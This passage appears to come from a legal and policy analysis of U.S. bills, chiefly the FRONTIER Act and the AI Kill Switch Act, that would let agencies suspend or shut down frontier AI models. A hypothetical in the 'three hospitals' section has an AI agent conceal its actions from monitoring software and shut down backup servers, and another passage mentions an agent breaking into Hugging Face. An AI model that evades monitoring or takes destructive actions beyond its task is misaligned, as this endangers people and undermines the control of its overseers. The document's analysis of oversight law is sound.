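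- It should give developers a prompt way into court. In *Touby*, the Supreme Court accepted a delay in reviewing drug bans partly because a defendant could still attack the ban at trial.

Mark and Scher add that Congress should specify what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. If a developer may release a model unless the government objects, an order to stop takes away something the developer already had, so the Constitution generally requires notice and a hearing. If nobody may release a model without approval, a developer still waiting for approval has a weaker claim to these protections.

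Some of these choices conflict. Each finding Congress requires is one more thing the agency must prove. A short expiry date forces staff to defend an old order when they could be testing new models. A hearing before the order protects a developer best, but the model's weights might be public before the hearing ends.

### The main proposals

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Their bill would have the Energy Department run a testing program for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer could not release such a model without taking part and giving the Department the information it asked for. But the bill sets no standard that a model must meet. If a developer cooperated and its model did badly, the Department would have no clear power to block its release, and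 a court would probably not let the Department infer one.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, contains the most detailed emergency power. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order would have to name the model, describe the danger and list the conditions for lifting the restriction. It would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid it by slightly changing and renaming the model. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so willfully would be a crime.

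The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a shorter U.S. House bill from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would have the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) require companies to keep the technical ability to cut off users or shut their systems down. After certain incidents, DHS could order a company to use that ability. The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop.

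| | AI Risk Evaluation Act | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A developer wants to release a model above 10^26 operations | A model above 10^26 operations presents an imminent catastrophic risk | A "covered incident" has happened outside testing |
| Decision-maker | Energy Secretary | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting Commerce and the intelligence director |
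| Standard | The developer takes part in testing | Risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Includes 10 deaths, $100 million in losses, or loss of control |
| Remedy | No release without taking part, and fines of at least $1 million a day | Suspend or restrict development, release or internal use | Any proportionate action, up to a shutdown |
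| Time limit | The program ends after seven years unless Congress renews it | 45 days for a provisional order, then renewable periods of 90 days | None |
| Review | Ordinary suit under the APA | Agency hearing, then a district court once the order is final | Petition to DHS, and review in the D.C. Circuit |

Anthropic has also drafted a bill, which Politico published on October 16, 2026. Under it, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. This gives developers the strongest protection of any of the proposals. Blocking a model could still be quick, because a federal judge can issue a temporary order within a day, but the government would first have to gather enough evidence to convince the judge. Safety advocates considered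 the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

The following month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a broader law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the labs, and a government power to block risky training. He also suggested that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A waiting period is easy to enforce once it starts, but "much stronger" is hard to define, and Congress would have to choose a measure or let an agency choose one.

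### Where the bills stood in December 2026

Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December. Of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer, none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for a September committee session on the FRONTIER Act and wanted to add language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

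The Kill Switch bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted Congress to pass it during the lame-duck session, the last weeks before newly elected members take their seats. House Democrats had just elected him to their fourth-highest post, so he will be in a better position to promote the bill in January. If it hasn't passed by then, it will die and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

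State law is the main point of dispute. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. It is aimed at laws such as those in California, New York and Illinois, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft that preceded the bill the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so much state law. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project similarly complained in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that it replaced "a state floor with a federal ceiling".

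On November 19, Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would keep state laws more protective than the federal one. Lieu has also said he would reject a federal ceiling. Their position makes legal as well as political sense, because if a court struck down part of a federal law that had displaced state laws, there might be no one with power over the problem until Congress acted again.

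### An incident at three hospitals

Suppose Congress has passed both House bills as introduced, and one company's AI agent meets the size tests in each. On Monday, March 1, 2027, a hospital chain asks the agent to cut its computing costs. The agent hides its actions from its monitoring software and shuts down backup servers at three hospitals. Staff restore the servers within hours, and nobody is hurt. The company finds out the same day.

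Under the Kill Switch Act, this is a covered incident because the agent concealed its actions from a monitoring system. The bill sets no minimum harm for that kind of incident. The company has 15 days to report it, so DHS might not hear about it until March 16. If the Secretary needs three days to consult other officials and decide, the order comes 18 days after the incident, on March 19. But the bill doesn't require DHS to wait for the company's report, so if the hospitals called DHS on the first day, the order could come on March 4.

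Under the FRONTIER Act, the company must report a loss of control within 72 hours, by March 4. If the Commerce Secretary takes another three days to act, a provisional order could bind the company on March 7, six days after the incident. That assumes the Secretary finds the danger too urgent to warn the company first. Otherwise the company gets a chance to fix the fault and be heard, and if that takes a week, the order would move to March 14.

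The Commerce Secretary would have more to prove, though, because nobody was hurt. The Secretary would have to argue that the same agent might seriously injure more than 50 patients, or cause over $1 billion in damage, by shutting down servers at many hospitals at once. That is plausible if hundreds of hospitals use the agent, but much less so if only a few do.

The bills also differ in what happens next. The company could challenge a DHS order in the D.C. Circuit immediately. It would also have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, and DHS would have five days to answer. But the order has no end date, so the agent would stay offline until DHS withdrew it or the court ruled.

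A Commerce order of March 7 would end by April 21 unless the Secretary replaced it with a final one. The company could request an agency hearing until March 17, and the Secretary would have 30 days to decide. Until there was a final order, the company couldn't go to court at all, except with certain constitutional claims. If the Secretary simply let the provisional order lapse, no judge would ever review it. The 18-day shutdown of Anthropic's models in June would have fitted easily within the 45 days. (The Secretary could not then issue a second provisional order against the same conduct without materially different facts.)

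If government testers instead discovered the agent's behavior in a laboratory, before any hospital had bought it, the FRONTIER Act would let Commerce act on the test result, but the Kill Switch Act would not let DHS act because it excludes incidents that occur during structured testing.

Because of this gap, the bill might not have covered the incident that drew attention to it. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the breach began during an internal test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, while the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others.

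### Wording that lawyers would fight over

Neither bill gives an agency the power to define the words that trigger an emergency order, so judges would define them.

The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of mass harm. Read literally, this requires the risk to exist now, but the harm may be years away. A model that could help someone build a chemical weapon would qualify even if nobody had tried to use it that way. Developers would reply that "imminent" must add a requirement, and they would cite the D.C. Circuit's September ruling that an energy emergency requires immediate action. Congress could settle this with one sentence, for example by saying that a risk is imminent if the harm could occur before the agency finished an ordinary rulemaking.

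Another dispute would be over help that people can already get elsewhere. The FRONTIER Act covers a model that gives "assistance that is not publicly available" in developing a weapon. In June, Anthropic argued that other companies' public models could find the same software flaws as its own, and under the bill it could argue that such help is therefore publicly available. But the bill excludes information from the definition of catastrophic risk only if the same information is available from something other than a general-purpose AI model, which suggests that a rival's model doesn't count. Maldonado, in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, wants the government to show that no open-weight or foreign model has the same capability before it restricts an American one. Her rule would prevent pointless bans, but once one developer had carelessly published a dangerous model, the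 government couldn't restrict other American models with the same capability.

The FRONTIER Act lets Commerce raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. Commerce could therefore exempt harmless models as computing power gets cheaper, but it could not extend the reporting duties or the emergency power to a dangerous model that needed less computing power than the threshold. The clause also mistakenly refers to "subsection (l)" of the definitions, which have only numbered paragraphs. A judge would probably work out what Congress meant, but a developer facing a shutdown would have good reason to raise the error in court.

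The Kill Switch Act has a better update clause, which would require DHS to revise the definitions of covered companies and systems every year. DHS would need to use that power soon, because the bill covers a company only if it earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If those words mean the particular system, a model released in January would be exempt until the following year, however dangerous it was. DHS could correct this by rule, though the bill gives it only 90 days to write its first rule, far less than agencies usually need.

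The FRONTIER Act would also make its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That would bar another letter like the one to Anthropic, but only if the official gave catastrophic risk as a substantial reason. A Secretary who cited the danger of diversion to China, as Lutnick did in late June, could argue that this requirement didn't apply.

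### How the EU updates its threshold

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also sets a threshold for general-purpose models, at 10^25 operations, which is a tenth of the one in the FRONTIER Act. The law presumes that a model above the threshold has the "high-impact capabilities" that bring extra safety duties, though the developer can try to show that it doesn't. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also apply those duties to a model below the threshold after considering factors such as how many people use it.

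The Commission can raise or lower the threshold, and add other tests, by a delegated act, which is a measure it adopts under a power the legislature has given it. The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, then have three months to object, which they can extend by three more. If neither objects, the change becomes law. Either can also take the power back.

Congress could copy the Commission's power to revise the threshold, but not the way legislators supervise that power. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that one chamber of Congress can't cancel an executive decision on its own. Both chambers would have to pass a resolution, and a President who supported the new threshold would probably veto it. An American statute therefore has to limit the agency in advance, with criteria that a court can enforce and perhaps an expiry date for the power.

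A delegated act also takes time, because the Commission has to prepare it and then allow months for objections. But the legislature doesn't have to vote to approve it, so the Commission can change a threshold even when legislators are busy or divided.

### Free speech and permission to publish

A law that requires permission to publish model weights also has to satisfy the First Amendment. Mark and Scher think the Constitution probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not weights, which only instruct a machine. They rely partly on *Bernstein v. Department of State* (1999), in which an appeals court distinguished encryption source code from object code, the version that a computer runs. That decision isn't binding, so Congress would be wise to include the safeguards from *Freedman*, the film censorship case. Anthropic's draft comes closest to those safeguards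 because the government would have to go to court first. The FRONTIER Act is weaker because, while a provisional order is in force, a developer can claim that the emergency power itself is unconstitutional, but perhaps not that a particular order violates its freedom of speech. Duties to publish information are a separate problem because they compel a company to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block a California law on disclosing training data but thought that xAI, which had sued, might still win. In *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) advise legislators to ask companies for facts about their products rather than judgments on contested issues. The FRONTIER Act's requirement to publish assessments of catastrophic risk could be vulnerable for that reason.

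### Abuse, capture and the people to do the work

A clear grant of power would make some abuses easier. When an official stretches an old statute, a judge can hold that Congress never granted the power. But if Congress has expressly let a Secretary shut down AI models, a spiteful order that meets the statute's terms may be lawful.

Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, replies that officials already have a worse form of this power, as the June letter showed. He proposes a statutory agency that could complete an emergency review within 72 hours and impose a temporary order. The agency would then have to publish a written determination within 30 days. Its remedies would range from a patch and extra monitoring for a narrow jailbreak to restricted access for a serious one.

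Rasser is right that a statute could improve on the June letter. But the fixed terms he proposes to protect the agency's leaders are now a much weaker safeguard than they look, because under *Trump v. Slaughter* the President can fire the head of an agency like this at any time. Written findings, graduated remedies and expiry dates matter more because they don't depend on who holds the office.

Large AI companies might also shape the law to suit themselves. Anthropic has already drafted a bill that would govern its own products. Detailed requirements can favor rich companies, which can afford the lawyers and auditors. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by requiring continuous review by an independent evaluator only for developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Commerce would license the evaluators and could revoke their licenses.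 The Secretary would still decide whether to restrict a model, which avoids the private nondelegation problem. But each developer would choose its own evaluator, so evaluators would have a reason to be lenient to keep their customers, whatever the rules on conflicts of interest. Rasser would fund oversight from the federal budget rather than industry fees.

The public would have no say before an emergency order, and there would often be no time for consultation. Congress can make up for some of this by moving the consultation earlier. Maldonado suggests a standard system for rating jailbreaks, like the one security researchers use for software flaws, so that "severe" has a fixed technical meaning. An agency could take comments on the ratings before it needed them. Publishing orders afterwards would also help. The FRONTIER Act requires Commerce to publish final orders, with redactions, but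 not provisional ones. Congress would receive the provisional orders within three days, and publishing redacted copies at the same time would cause almost no delay.

Expertise may be the hardest problem. According to Rasser, Commerce's testing office, CAISI, has about 30 staff, has received around $30 million in total since 2024, and spends a tenth as much as its British counterpart. He argues that a 72-hour review is still realistic, because CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations and staff would be checking one specific claim against tests they had already run. That works for a jailbreak in a model the office knows, but it would work less well for a new kind of danger or for two emergencies in the same week. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that a properly equipped CAISI would cost about $84 million a year, which neither House bill provides. The Kill Switch Act would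 also give the decision to DHS, while most of the government's experience of testing frontier models is at Commerce.
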